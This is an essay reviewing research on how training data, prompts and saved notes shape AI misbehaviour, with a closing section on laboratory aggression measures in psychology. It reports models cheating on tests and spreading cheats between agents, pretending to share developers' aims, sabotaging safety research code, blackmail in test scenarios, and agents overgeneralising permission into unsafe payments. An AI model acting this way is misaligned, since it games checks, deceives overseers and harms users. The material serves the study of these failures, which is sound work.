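The essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that training on documents about good AI may work for today's models but fail for more capable ones. A more capable model might recognise the documents as fabrications, because nothing else in its training text refers to the events in them. Its training text would also include real discussions of how developers try to control AI. It might then see itself in a familiar kind of story, in which a child discovers that its parents have hidden the truth about the world, and rebels. The essay recommends stating ethical principles openly, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, rather than giving a model a false picture of the world.

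Commenters on the essay replied that there is no evidence for this, and that a model given good expectations early seems less likely to resent its later training than one without them. They also pointed to an experiment in which how reliable a document's source was said to be made little difference to whether a model absorbed the document's claims. The essay's author answered that this experiment used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents, and that larger models might treat invented claims differently.

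The essay's prediction comes from human stories. A model could learn the role of the deceived child from them, but it is unknown whether it would apply that role to itself. Both sides agree on an easy precaution: telling the model that the documents are synthetic and what they are for. Developers could train one model on labelled documents and another on unlabelled ones, and check whether the label weakens the effect of the good examples.

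## Experiments that change the framing, the reasons or the permission

Labelling a document as synthetic may affect what a model learns from the events in it, even though the events stay the same. Other experiments change the context more. Some researchers have rewritten harmful web pages so that they explain the harm. Others have kept a harmful act word for word and changed only the request before it, or have told a model that it was allowed to cheat. These experiments are the closest tests of whether context and excuses matter to language models in the way they seem to matter to people.

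### Rewriting harmful web pages

Maini and colleagues scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and used the explanatory rewrites only for pages scored 1 to 3. They turned pages scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then turned those conversations into articles with a moral lesson. They also scattered a warning marker through harmful passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to the marker.

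The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion weights and measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Ordinary safety training brought the rate close to zero in every model. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured the rate again.

| Pretraining text | Attack success after the mathematics |
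|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rephrased pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers and the search | 8.4% |

Deleting the harmful pages made the model slightly easier to misuse, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise a harmful request. In the figures Maini and colleagues report, the markers and search lowered attack success by 11.6 points, the refusals by 8.5 and the moral lessons by 5.1, although the researchers write that the moral lessons brought the largest gain. Adding the parts in a different order might change this ranking, since each new part had less left to improve.

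The markers worked best when the researchers used them throughout pretraining. When they introduced them only in fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded after the mathematics training. So a large part of the improvement came from keeping harmful passages, labelling them, and using the label to steer what the model wrote.

The rephrasing instructions were to put a warning or some context before any sensitive idea and to make every sentence safe on its own. This avoids the problem of a moral that comes too late, but it means the experiment didn't test whether a condemnation at the end of an otherwise unchanged page would help. Attack success also measures how a model responds to a user who asks for something harmful, which may have little to do with how it behaves when nobody asks for anything harmful.

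Some of the same researchers later varied when the rewritten material entered training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on safe text and introduced this material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the models that got it after 20% or 60% were usually the safest, and before post-training the model that never got it was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With the search procedure, introducing it from the beginning was usually better, probably because the search relies on a strong link between the marker and harmful text.

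Sam and colleagues compare delaying the safety material to how people learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars. But they also suggest a simpler explanation, that the material competes with basic language learning if it comes too early. Models that started earlier also saw more of the material, so timing and amount changed together, although safety didn't rise steadily with the amount.

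Deletion may also have reduced the model's knowledge. The model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model whose training included the rewritten material from the start. Their averages across seven tests were much closer, at 36.1% and 37.2%.

### The same code, requested for a class

Rewriting a page changes both the events it describes and the comments on them. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) held the act constant. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The user had not asked for the flaw, and the assistant didn't mention it.

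*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. About 20% of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others.

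Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class about security. These models did not become broadly misaligned. This comparison kept the conduct identical and changed only the request, whereas most comparisons in the research on suicide reporting don't isolate the situation in this way. The researchers think the original code taught the model something about the assistant's intentions. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program probably means harm, while someone who writes a flawed example for a teacher is being helpful.

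A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model starts by treating the assistant as 99% likely to be helpful and 1% likely to be malicious. A malicious assistant inserts a flaw half the time and a helpful one 1% of the time. After one flawed answer, the probability of malice is

p(malicious | flaw) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

A second flawed answer would raise the probability of malice to about 96%. But if the user asked for a flaw, both kinds of assistant would probably provide one, so the probability would stay at about 1%. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it favours any change that makes the flawed code easier to predict, including making the assistant more malicious.

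### The character behind the bad advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such a change inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about two million patterns, or features, many of which people can interpret. After fine-tuning the model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, they noted which features had become more active. Then they strengthened or weakened those features to see which affected the model's behaviour.

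The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

Wang and colleagues explain this in a way similar to the persona selection model. They propose that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the pretrained characters most likely to give it, and that the model takes on those characters' other habits too. This would also explain why the change was easy to reverse, since about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the misalignment.

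If the characters come from stories, deleting the stories might be a remedy. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found similar features in four other models. In one model, strengthening a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then searched a million web documents and found that those activating such features most included many stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

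Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content did once a language model had turned it into questions and answers. The models may have learned what villains are like from fiction, but further training on stories about villains was not enough to make the assistant behave like one. The question-and-answer format may have made the difference by presenting the conduct as the assistant's own, or the language model's wording may have made the difference instead. The experiment also does not show what would happen if developers removed such stories from pretraining, before the model had learned the characters.

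*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) questions whether the assistant becomes a villain. Researchers had three models play eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard, and answer a questionnaire about moral values. The characters gave little weight to care and fairness, though some rated loyalty, authority or purity very highly. None of them answered like models trained on insecure code, which suggests the training may damage the assistant's character without replacing it with another. Eight invented characters are a small sample, and changing a feature directly is stronger evidence than a questionnaire. But Wang and colleagues also found that no single feature reproduced the whole pattern of bad behaviour in any fine-tuned model, so "toxic persona" is probably too simple a description.

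### Permission to cheat

The classroom requests made the flawed code acceptable by giving it a good purpose. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested permission alone. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that they gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with code for their own safety study, it tried to sabotage the work.

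The researchers then repeated the training with a sentence in the prompt saying that cheating was allowed. The model still cheated, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Models that learned to cheat despite a strict warning against it ended up more misaligned than the others. Giving the model permission to cheat during training is known as inoculation prompting, and Anthropic says it uses this method in training Claude.

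In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the prompt was removed. Their explanation is that the prompt had already made Spanish unsurprising, so training put little pressure on the model to change its general choice of language.

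This fits next-token training, which pushes the model toward each token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a cheating answer has a probability of 0.1 without permission and 0.7 with it, permission cuts the initial push from 0.9 to 0.3. A warning might lower the probability to 0.02 and raise the push to 0.98. Reinforcement learning is more complicated because the model writes the answers itself and receives a score, but an act that contradicts the prompt may similarly require a larger change in the model's character.

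Two further results support the explanation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly a prompt brings out the bad behaviour before training, the better it prevents the model from learning that behaviour. Tan and colleagues taught a model an arbitrary association between a name and a way of answering. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it. An inoculation prompt must therefore make the model more likely to produce the behaviour when the prompt is present.

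### Why permission seems to harm people and help models

Research on people suggests the opposite, since dehumanizing remarks made Bandura's students more aggressive and Sykes and Matza thought that excuses make offences possible. Much of the conflict disappears because the studies measure different things. Criminologists ask whether an excuse makes someone more likely to steal, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues measured what else their model did once it had learned to cheat. The model cheated with or without permission because cheating was rewarded. Permission may well encourage the cheating itself, since *Shallow Beliefs* notes that such prompts can speed up learning to cheat.

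Sykes and Matza's theory describes a similar effect. Just as an excuse lets a boy steal while still believing that stealing is wrong, permission lets the model cheat without giving up its other good behaviour. This worries a criminologist because the boy can go on stealing, but a developer who can't prevent every instance of cheating may welcome the same effect because it limits the damage.

The permission was also genuine, because it came from the developers who set the rules, whereas a boy who tells himself that the shop can afford the loss has no permission from the shopkeeper. The boy can also use his excuse again in the next shop, but the developers remove the permission after training. If this last difference matters, the bad behaviour should return when a later prompt resembles the permission.

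Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that described this behaviour. When they used the same prompt after training, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate was 11.6% when the model had trained on wrong answers it had written itself. Including written reasoning in the training examples lowered the rate further in another model, which may help explain why Anthropic's version, which had both features, worked so well.

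The classroom requests had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on them gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a new question was worded like the classroom requests, and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o models trained the same way gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with that wording.

Sometimes even an opposite instruction brings the behaviour back. In another experiment, the training examples contained answers that matched details of Hitler's life, and the prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Some of the models later called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts brought suppressed behaviour back most strongly when the model's internal representations of them were most similar to its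 representation of the training prompt, and this similarity predicted the effect better than the wording alone.

According to *Shallow Beliefs*, the UK AI Security Institute tried to repeat MacDiarmid and colleagues' result and found no measurable benefit from permission. The paper's own experiment, which used Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, did find a benefit. Models that learned to cheat with permission behaved about as well as models that never learned to cheat.

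*Shallow Beliefs* tried to give permission through training documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. Models that trained on these documents and then learned to cheat had higher misalignment scores (0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1) than models that learned to cheat with neither documents nor permission (0.25 to 0.36). Other documents linked cheating to a new and unrelated trait, a habit of judging acts by their consequences, and models that trained on them and later learned to cheat did acquire the habit. The researchers suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break the existing one between cheating and bad character. Training on an article that argues AI systems may cheat is therefore no substitute for giving permission in the prompt.

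### Adding reasons to good examples

A developer with good examples to train on has to decide how much explanation to include in them. Kutasov and colleagues began with about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4 faced a temptation and did nothing wrong. The situations closely resembled the researchers' tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Even so, training on the transcripts lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

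They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be honest, work openly and respect legitimate rules, and deleted the instructions before training. In these answers the assistant more often discussed its values and explained its choice. Training on the best version lowered the misalignment rate to about 3%, and the results were similar when the researchers made all the sets of transcripts the same size. Examples of good conduct were therefore not enough on their own, although the instructions may have improved the answers in other ways besides adding reasons.

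In the next set of examples, which were much less like the tests, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the temptation transcripts. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the values Anthropic had set out for it. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

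Training in these experiments was more effective when the well-behaved answer followed a prompt telling the model to stop at nothing, which mirrors inoculation prompting. Good behaviour is surprising after such a prompt, just as cheating is surprising after a warning against it, and in both cases the surprising behaviour seems to generalise more widely.

In Kutasov and colleagues' other experiments, documents about Claude's values and stories in which an AI behaves admirably together cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Like the tale of George Washington and the cherry tree, the stories offer an example to follow, but they also describe the character's thoughts, so they can show why it acts as it does. The researchers acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked just as well.

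*It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026) suggests caution about how much teaching a model reasons changes its behavior. The researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions, or statements of the model's values, with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one required the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to the United States. The models could state the reasons they had learned, but their behavior differed little.

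The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Kutasov and colleagues' best examples applied reasons to a particular dilemma. Where the constitutions gave reasons, they attached a general justification to each rule. One justification was that the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on trust, which has little to do with why it is wrong to help a murderer. All three models also practised reasoning about their rules, so even the one whose constitution gave no reasons had examples of how to apply them.

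### Depicted reward and direct reward

A story in which an AI cheats and wins praise describes a reward given to a character, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the model's own output. Bandura's film of an adult being rewarded differed in the same way from the stickers he offered the children. The difference matters more for a language model, because a direct reward applies to the act itself and a story's ending can't.

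*It's Just a Small Weapon* shows how strong direct reward can be. The researchers rewarded gpt-oss-20b, with and without prior training on a constitution, for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model, without the constitution, gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of these requests at the start and 82% after 60 rounds of training. The models trained on a constitution had reached 60% by then, and after 120 rounds they were at about the same level as the original. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other questions slowed this only a little, and they still reached 65%.

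After the rewards, the models trained on a constitution still retained their rules, but before 92% of their harmful answers they generated arguments that the rules did not apply. One described a shiv, a home-made knife, as "just a small weapon". The original model, given the same rewards, produced such arguments before only 34% of its harmful answers. These arguments closely resemble the excuses that Sykes and Matza described, and they were more common in the models with more rules to get around. But the original model did as much harm with fewer excuses, so the excuses were evidently not necessary for the harm.

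In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that had read documents that presented cheating favourably learned to cheat sooner and more reliably once cheating was rewarded. The documents also described how to cheat, so the models may have learned the techniques, the approval or both. Nobody has yet compared how much direct reward models need before they cheat, depending on whether they have read stories that show the same cheating being praised, punished or ignored.

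When the two conflict, direct reward seems to have more influence, much as direct experience outweighed observed rewards for Cigales's preschool children. The improvements Kutasov and colleagues got from documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training pushed in the same direction by rewarding harmless behaviour. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from cheating on tasks that reward cheating.

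However, some of the constitution's effect remained after direct reward for cheating. After training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the models with a constitution also learned to cheat on such tasks. But on short writing tasks, which were unlike the rewarded tasks, they still cheated about half as often as the original model.

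## Harmful text in the prompt compared with harmful text in training

Harmful text can also reach a trained assistant through the prompt. A user may tell it a long story of betrayal, or the assistant may open a file containing a colleague's dishonest code. By analogy with the General Aggression Model, text in the prompt may work like a prime, while text in training may teach something like a script.

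If so, a harmful passage in a prompt should affect a model just by being there. It should bring out only tendencies the model already has, and its influence should end when someone removes it. Experiments from 2026 support only part of this.

### Negative stories before moral questions

In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) placed negative stories before standard test questions about right and wrong. They tested ten models from eight developers, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2. Of the 300 stories, 100 came from real homicide cases and 200 described everyday wrongs such as deception and invasions of privacy.

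Accuracy fell by 12% to 31% on average. After the homicide stories, GPT-4.1-mini went from 60% correct to 49%, and Mistral-7B from 53% to 39%, while a Nemotron model with 49 billion weights hardly changed. First-person stories lowered accuracy more than third-person accounts of the same events.

Some models became stricter and condemned harmless everyday behaviour, which also counts as an error, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean looser morals. The experiment also had no neutral stories of the same length for comparison. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy on mathematics, programming and other tasks fell by 14% to 85% as the input grew longer, and that it fell even when the filler was blank space. Length could therefore explain much of the drop on the moral questions, though probably not the difference between first-person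 and third-person stories.

Yu and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic tasks, such as counselling a student or advising on a divorce, partly through a commercial talking avatar. Without the stories, a model advised a bullied student to talk to someone trustworthy, but after stories about bullying it said it might be safer to stop hoping for help. The researchers conclude that the effect spreads to real use, but they present selected pairs of replies and don't report how many changed, so we can't tell how common such a shift is.

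*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) scored how strongly six commercial models endorsed a premature decision, from 0 to 100, and used a neutral conversation as a control. The average score was 18.6 after the neutral conversation and 31.5 after one in which the user was distressed. Scores were only 6.4 points higher after the neutral conversation than with no earlier conversation, which was not a significant difference, so length is unlikely to be the main cause. But the distressed person was also the one asking for advice, so a tendency to agree with upset users would produce the same result without any change in how the models judge right and wrong.

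### The same bad advice as an example and as a document

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful text the same and changed how they presented it. They used sets of eight answers that gave reckless advice about money or extreme sports. They presented the answers either as an assistant's replies, in a pattern for the model to continue, or as excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, more than half of which were unrelated to money, danger or health.

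Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers more often after seeing advice in examples than after seeing the same advice in documents. The gap was 30 percentage points for financial advice and 32 for sports, and the rate after the documents stayed below 1%. The gap was nearly as large on the unrelated questions. For instance, when asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model that had seen the examples recommended cutting off the person's social support.

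Exposure to the words alone therefore had almost no effect. The question-and-answer layout didn't cause the misalignment either, since the same pairs had no effect when the researchers labelled them as bad examples. But when they asked the model to continue in the style of the financial documents, 68% of its answers were misaligned. The same request after harmless documents of equal length produced no misaligned answers. In another test, the rate was between 40% and 56%, but it fell to zero when a system message marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence.

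This looks more like following an instruction than like priming. In Berkowitz and LePage's experiment, nobody asked the angry participants to behave like people with guns. Gemini, by contrast, was affected only when there was some sign that it should carry on in the same way. The effect also varied between models. Grok 4.1 followed the bad advice when it appeared in the assistant's own earlier replies but mostly ignored it when it appeared in a tool's output. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect.

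Documents had more influence in training than in prompts. Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents about AI misconduct changed their models' choices. This may be because a model in pretraining has to predict every passage as if it were writing it, so no text serves only as reference material. Presentation may still matter in later training, since Vetter and colleagues' documents about villains reliably affected an assistant only when written as questions and answers.

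### Agents that see a teammate cheat

The examples in Liu and colleagues' prompts came from an imaginary assistant. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied AI agents that could read each other's work. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agents had instructions not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete.

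When a shared file showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents running one OpenAI model cheated too, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

One of Vaid's experiments closely resembles Bandura's film of a punished adult. Vaid added a line to the file about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. With this line, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

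They may have done so because the file also showed them how to pass the test. Agents working alone cheated in 4 of 60 cases, and in 12 of 60 after seeing a working cheat with no author's name. Telling agents that an accepted teammate had written it made no further difference. But the label "accepted" clearly mattered in other experiments, so agents seem to have learned both how to cheat and what the system would tolerate.

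Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, used similar tasks to test Sutherland's theory. Researchers can assign an agent's teammates at random, so an agent's choice of companions can't explain the results. In 420 teams, a scripted teammate admitted cheating and said everyone does it, said it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent. The other agents cheated in 66.2% of cases with the dishonest teammate, 55.7% with the honest one and 62.9% with the silent one.

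The models behind these averages differed widely. Two Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, whatever the teammate said. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78% of cases with a silent teammate, 98% with a dishonest one and 45% with an honest one.

The excuse also spread. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal practice after the dishonest message, compared with 3.4% after silence. Some called it "the team norm". This is rare direct evidence that an excuse can pass from one agent to another, but it doesn't show that the excuse caused any cheating, because the scripted message combined the act, the method and the excuse, and the researchers did not test them separately.

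### Learning from what happens to others

A model can read in its prompt that someone else suffered for an act before it chooses what to do. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this with twelve models acting as purchasing assistants. An environmental rule covered the purchase, but certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt mentioned an unlikely audit and a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time. Adding that another company had been fined raised this to 92%, and raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 12% to 80%.

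News that another company had escaped an audit had a weaker effect, significantly reducing compliance in only two models. Vicarious punishment can therefore work within a prompt. The other company's fine could simply be a cue that someone enforces the rule, as observed rewards are cues in Cigales's account, so the effect doesn't require the models to have anything like fear.

Other people's results can also show which choices pay. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, tested whether language-model agents benefit from this information. Ten copies of a model played a game for 100 rounds, each time choosing one of 25 options with different average payoffs. In the social version, an agent could first look at what another agent had chosen and earned. Looking, thinking and choosing all used tokens from the same limited budget. The researchers compared the two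 versions at equal cost:

ΔJ(C) = J(social, C) − J(solo, C)

J is the average expected payoff of the options the agents are choosing by the time the group has used C tokens. The difference in J was +0.14 for Qwen3-14B, +0.37 for Ministral-3-14B and −1.24 for GPT-OSS-20B. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A simple algorithm without a language model earned about 26 more points over the 100 rounds when it could observe others, so the information was useful, but the language models did not use it well.

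The GPT-OSS agents did copy, and in 93% of comparable cases the option they copied was better than any they had found themselves. But the group then settled on a few options and stopped exploring. Some Qwen agents used so many tokens deliberating that they never made a choice. Forcing agents to explore fixed the first problem and reserving tokens for the choice fixed the second, but neither gave a reliable advantage over agents working alone.

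In a second set of experiments, agents wrote and revised instruction files for themselves and could copy each other's. Again, observing other agents did not clearly improve accuracy at equal cost, though one model improved sooner and another used fewer tokens.

Showing a model others' outcomes in a prompt can therefore change what it does without improving its overall performance. Vaid's agents also copied readily, even after a teammate was punished. A developer who puts accounts of past failures in a prompt should check how the model responds, because it may copy the method despite the warning. But Jha and colleagues studied payoffs, not misconduct, so their results are only indirect evidence about moral lessons.

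### When the text outlasts the conversation

As the comparison with priming suggests, the effect of a prompt is temporary and ends when the prompt is removed. *Layered Mutability* (2026) points out that restoring the original prompt and clearing any saved memory gives the model exactly the same input as before. Its behaviour must then be the same, apart from random variation. In people, the effect of priming fades gradually, and nobody can delete it.

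While the text remains in the prompt, it can affect other tasks. In Vaid's study, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

A prompt also resembles a prime in that it draws on earlier learning. A model can continue the pattern of a reckless adviser only because it learned in training how such a person writes. Unlike a prime, a prompt can contain a procedure the model has never seen. The instruction files in Jha and colleagues' experiments were such procedures, which agents wrote, copied and revised while the weights stayed fixed.

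Saved notes make the distinction between prompt and training even less clear, because they carry over into later sessions. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do harmless chores and write notes for later use. In one example, a user told an agent during a file clean-up that it needn't keep asking for confirmation. The agent recorded this as a general rule, and in a later simulation it sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. With such notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of high-stakes tests, compared with less than 1% without them.

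The original conversations contained nothing harmful, but 93% of 599 notes were broader than what the user had said. Rehearsal broadens a script in a similar way in Huesmann's account, but here the weights did not change. The full transcript usually did less damage than the note, probably because it preserved the circumstances in which the user gave permission.

Ideas can also spread between agents through saved files. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and that a brief warning stopped nearly all of the spread.

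| Where the text is | How long the effect lasts | What changes | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Until the text leaves the prompt | The model's current input | Ask the same question with the passage, without it, and with a neutral passage of equal length |
| Saved notes | Until someone deletes or corrects the notes | The input to every session that loads them | Compare new sessions with and without the notes |
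| Training data | Until further training changes it | The weights | Compare with a model trained without the text, using ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the text |

Testing a model only with ordinary prompts can miss a change in its weights. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing bad examples with harmless ones, or training on harmless examples afterwards, can make a model look safe until a prompt resembles the original training data. Reading an agent's notes is also unreliable, because Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note was did not consistently predict unsafe behaviour.

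A prompt can also change a model's weights indirectly, because developers train models on text that models have written. Kutasov and colleagues did this deliberately when they trained Claude on answers written under instructions that they left out of the training data. It could also happen by accident. Suppose an agent passes a test by copying a cheat from a teammate's file, and its developer adds the agent's code to the training data without that file. The training example would then include the cheat but not its source, so the model might learn to cheat even when nothing in its prompt shows it how. If the file stayed in the example, the model might learn to cheat mainly when it sees such a file, much as inoculation prompting ties bad behaviour to a prompt.

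Vaid considers it an open question whether accepted cheats in training data cause lasting misalignment. Developers could find out by training two copies of a model on the same code, except that only one copy's data includes the teammate's file, and then giving both new problems to solve alone.

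## Whether the tests measure what they are named for

Even that comparison would be useful only if the new problems were a good test of cheating. Psychologists have had the same difficulty with aggression for decades. They can study only mild harm in the laboratory, so they have to argue that it is the same kind of behaviour as more serious aggression.

### Noise blasts and hot sauce

In the competitive reaction time task, participants believe they are competing against another person to react faster. Before each round, they choose the volume, and often the length, of a blast of noise for their opponent. Whoever reacts more slowly hears the blast the other player chose. Usually there is no opponent, and a computer determines who wins and how loud the participant's blasts are. The original version, from 1967, used electric shocks. *Regulating Anger under Stress via Cognitive Reappraisal and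 Sadness* describes a more recent version in which the noise ranged from 60 decibels to 105 (about as loud as a smoke alarm) and lasted up to five seconds.

In the hot-sauce task, participants think they are in a study of food preferences. The experimenter typically tells them that another person dislikes spicy food, then asks them to pour the hot sauce that this person will have to eat. The more they pour, the more aggressive the researchers consider them.

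In *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms*, McCarthy and Elson (2018) define aggression much as Anderson and Bushman do. By this definition, even a slightly unpleasant blast of noise can be aggressive, but only if the participant intends harm. Someone who sets a loud blast to distract the opponent and win the next round may just be competitive.

### Many ways to score the same blasts

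A participant who sets the loudness and duration of a noise blast in each of 25 rounds produces 50 numbers, which researchers must turn into a measure of aggression. Some have used only the first round, because the opponent hasn't yet provoked the participant. Others have averaged the loudness, counted the loudest blasts, or multiplied loudness by the square root or the logarithm of duration. *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2016 Malte Elson found 157 methods of scoring the task in 130 publications.

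The choice can reverse a result. Suppose three people play a violent game and three play a peaceful one. Each person then chooses a loudness from 1 to 10 in each of five rounds.

| Player | Game | Loudness settings | Average | Settings of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Violent | 9, 2, 9, 2, 3 | 5.0 | 2 |
| Ben | Violent | 10, 1, 8, 3, 1 | 4.6 | 2 |
| Cem | Violent | 2, 9, 2, 10, 4 | 5.4 | 2 |
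| Dan | Peaceful | 6, 6, 7, 6, 5 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Eva | Peaceful | 5, 7, 6, 7, 7 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Fay | Peaceful | 7, 5, 5, 6, 5 | 5.6 | 0 |

The players of the peaceful game gave louder blasts on average (6.0 against 5.0), but the players of the violent game gave more very loud ones (six against none). Which group counts as more aggressive therefore depends on the score used. Both scores are defensible, since an average uses all the data and a very loud blast is more clearly hostile than a moderate one.

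Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, scored each of three data sets in up to 13 published ways. In one data set, 84 people had played a shooting game with either a grenade launcher or a toy gun that fired tennis balls. Those with the grenade launcher chose the loudest settings significantly more often, but they also chose the quietest settings more often. The average loudness did not differ significantly between the two groups. Depending on the scoring method, a researcher could have reported that the violent game increased aggression, reduced it or had no effect.

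None of the 13 scores differed significantly in the second data set, which had 214 participants. In the third, only one of the six applicable scores did. If a game had no effect and the 13 scores were independent of each other, a researcher who tried them all would have a 49% chance of at least one significant result. The scores overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still above the intended 5%. Reporting only the significant scores would add to the publication bias in experiments on violent games.

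### The case for the noise task

Some evidence links the task's scores to aggression. *Validating a Standardized Approach to the Taylor Aggression Paradigm* reports two preregistered studies, with 177 and 167 participants, that used a fixed version of the task. People set harsher blasts after the experimenters provoked them, and the scores agreed with other laboratory measures and with traits usually linked to aggression. The evidence was mixed on whether the scores are related to behaviour outside the laboratory and whether they measure aggression rather than something else.

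The scoring may also matter less than Elson and colleagues' results suggest. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) reanalysed four samples with 600 people in total and found that scores from different scoring methods had quite similar correlations with personality traits. This is reassuring for research on who is more aggressive, but less so for experiments on media. When a game has little or no effect, even slightly different scores can change whether the result is statistically significant.

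Lobbestael and colleagues looked for a better score in the data. Among 423 people who played 30 rounds, the noise settings fell into two groups, before and after the first unpleasant noise from the opponent. They recommend averaging each group separately. The score after provocation was more closely related to people's reports of hitting back when provoked than to their reports of planned aggression, as it should be. However, the two groups did not appear in a 25-round version, which had fewer rounds before the first provocation, so this method also depends on the details of the task.

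Correlations with traits don't prove that the task measures aggression. Elson and colleagues repeat an example from the earlier critics Tedeschi and Quigley. Hot weather makes people drink more in daily life and judge others more harshly in the laboratory, but drinking isn't a form of harsh judgement. Likewise, aggressive people might set louder blasts because they are more competitive.

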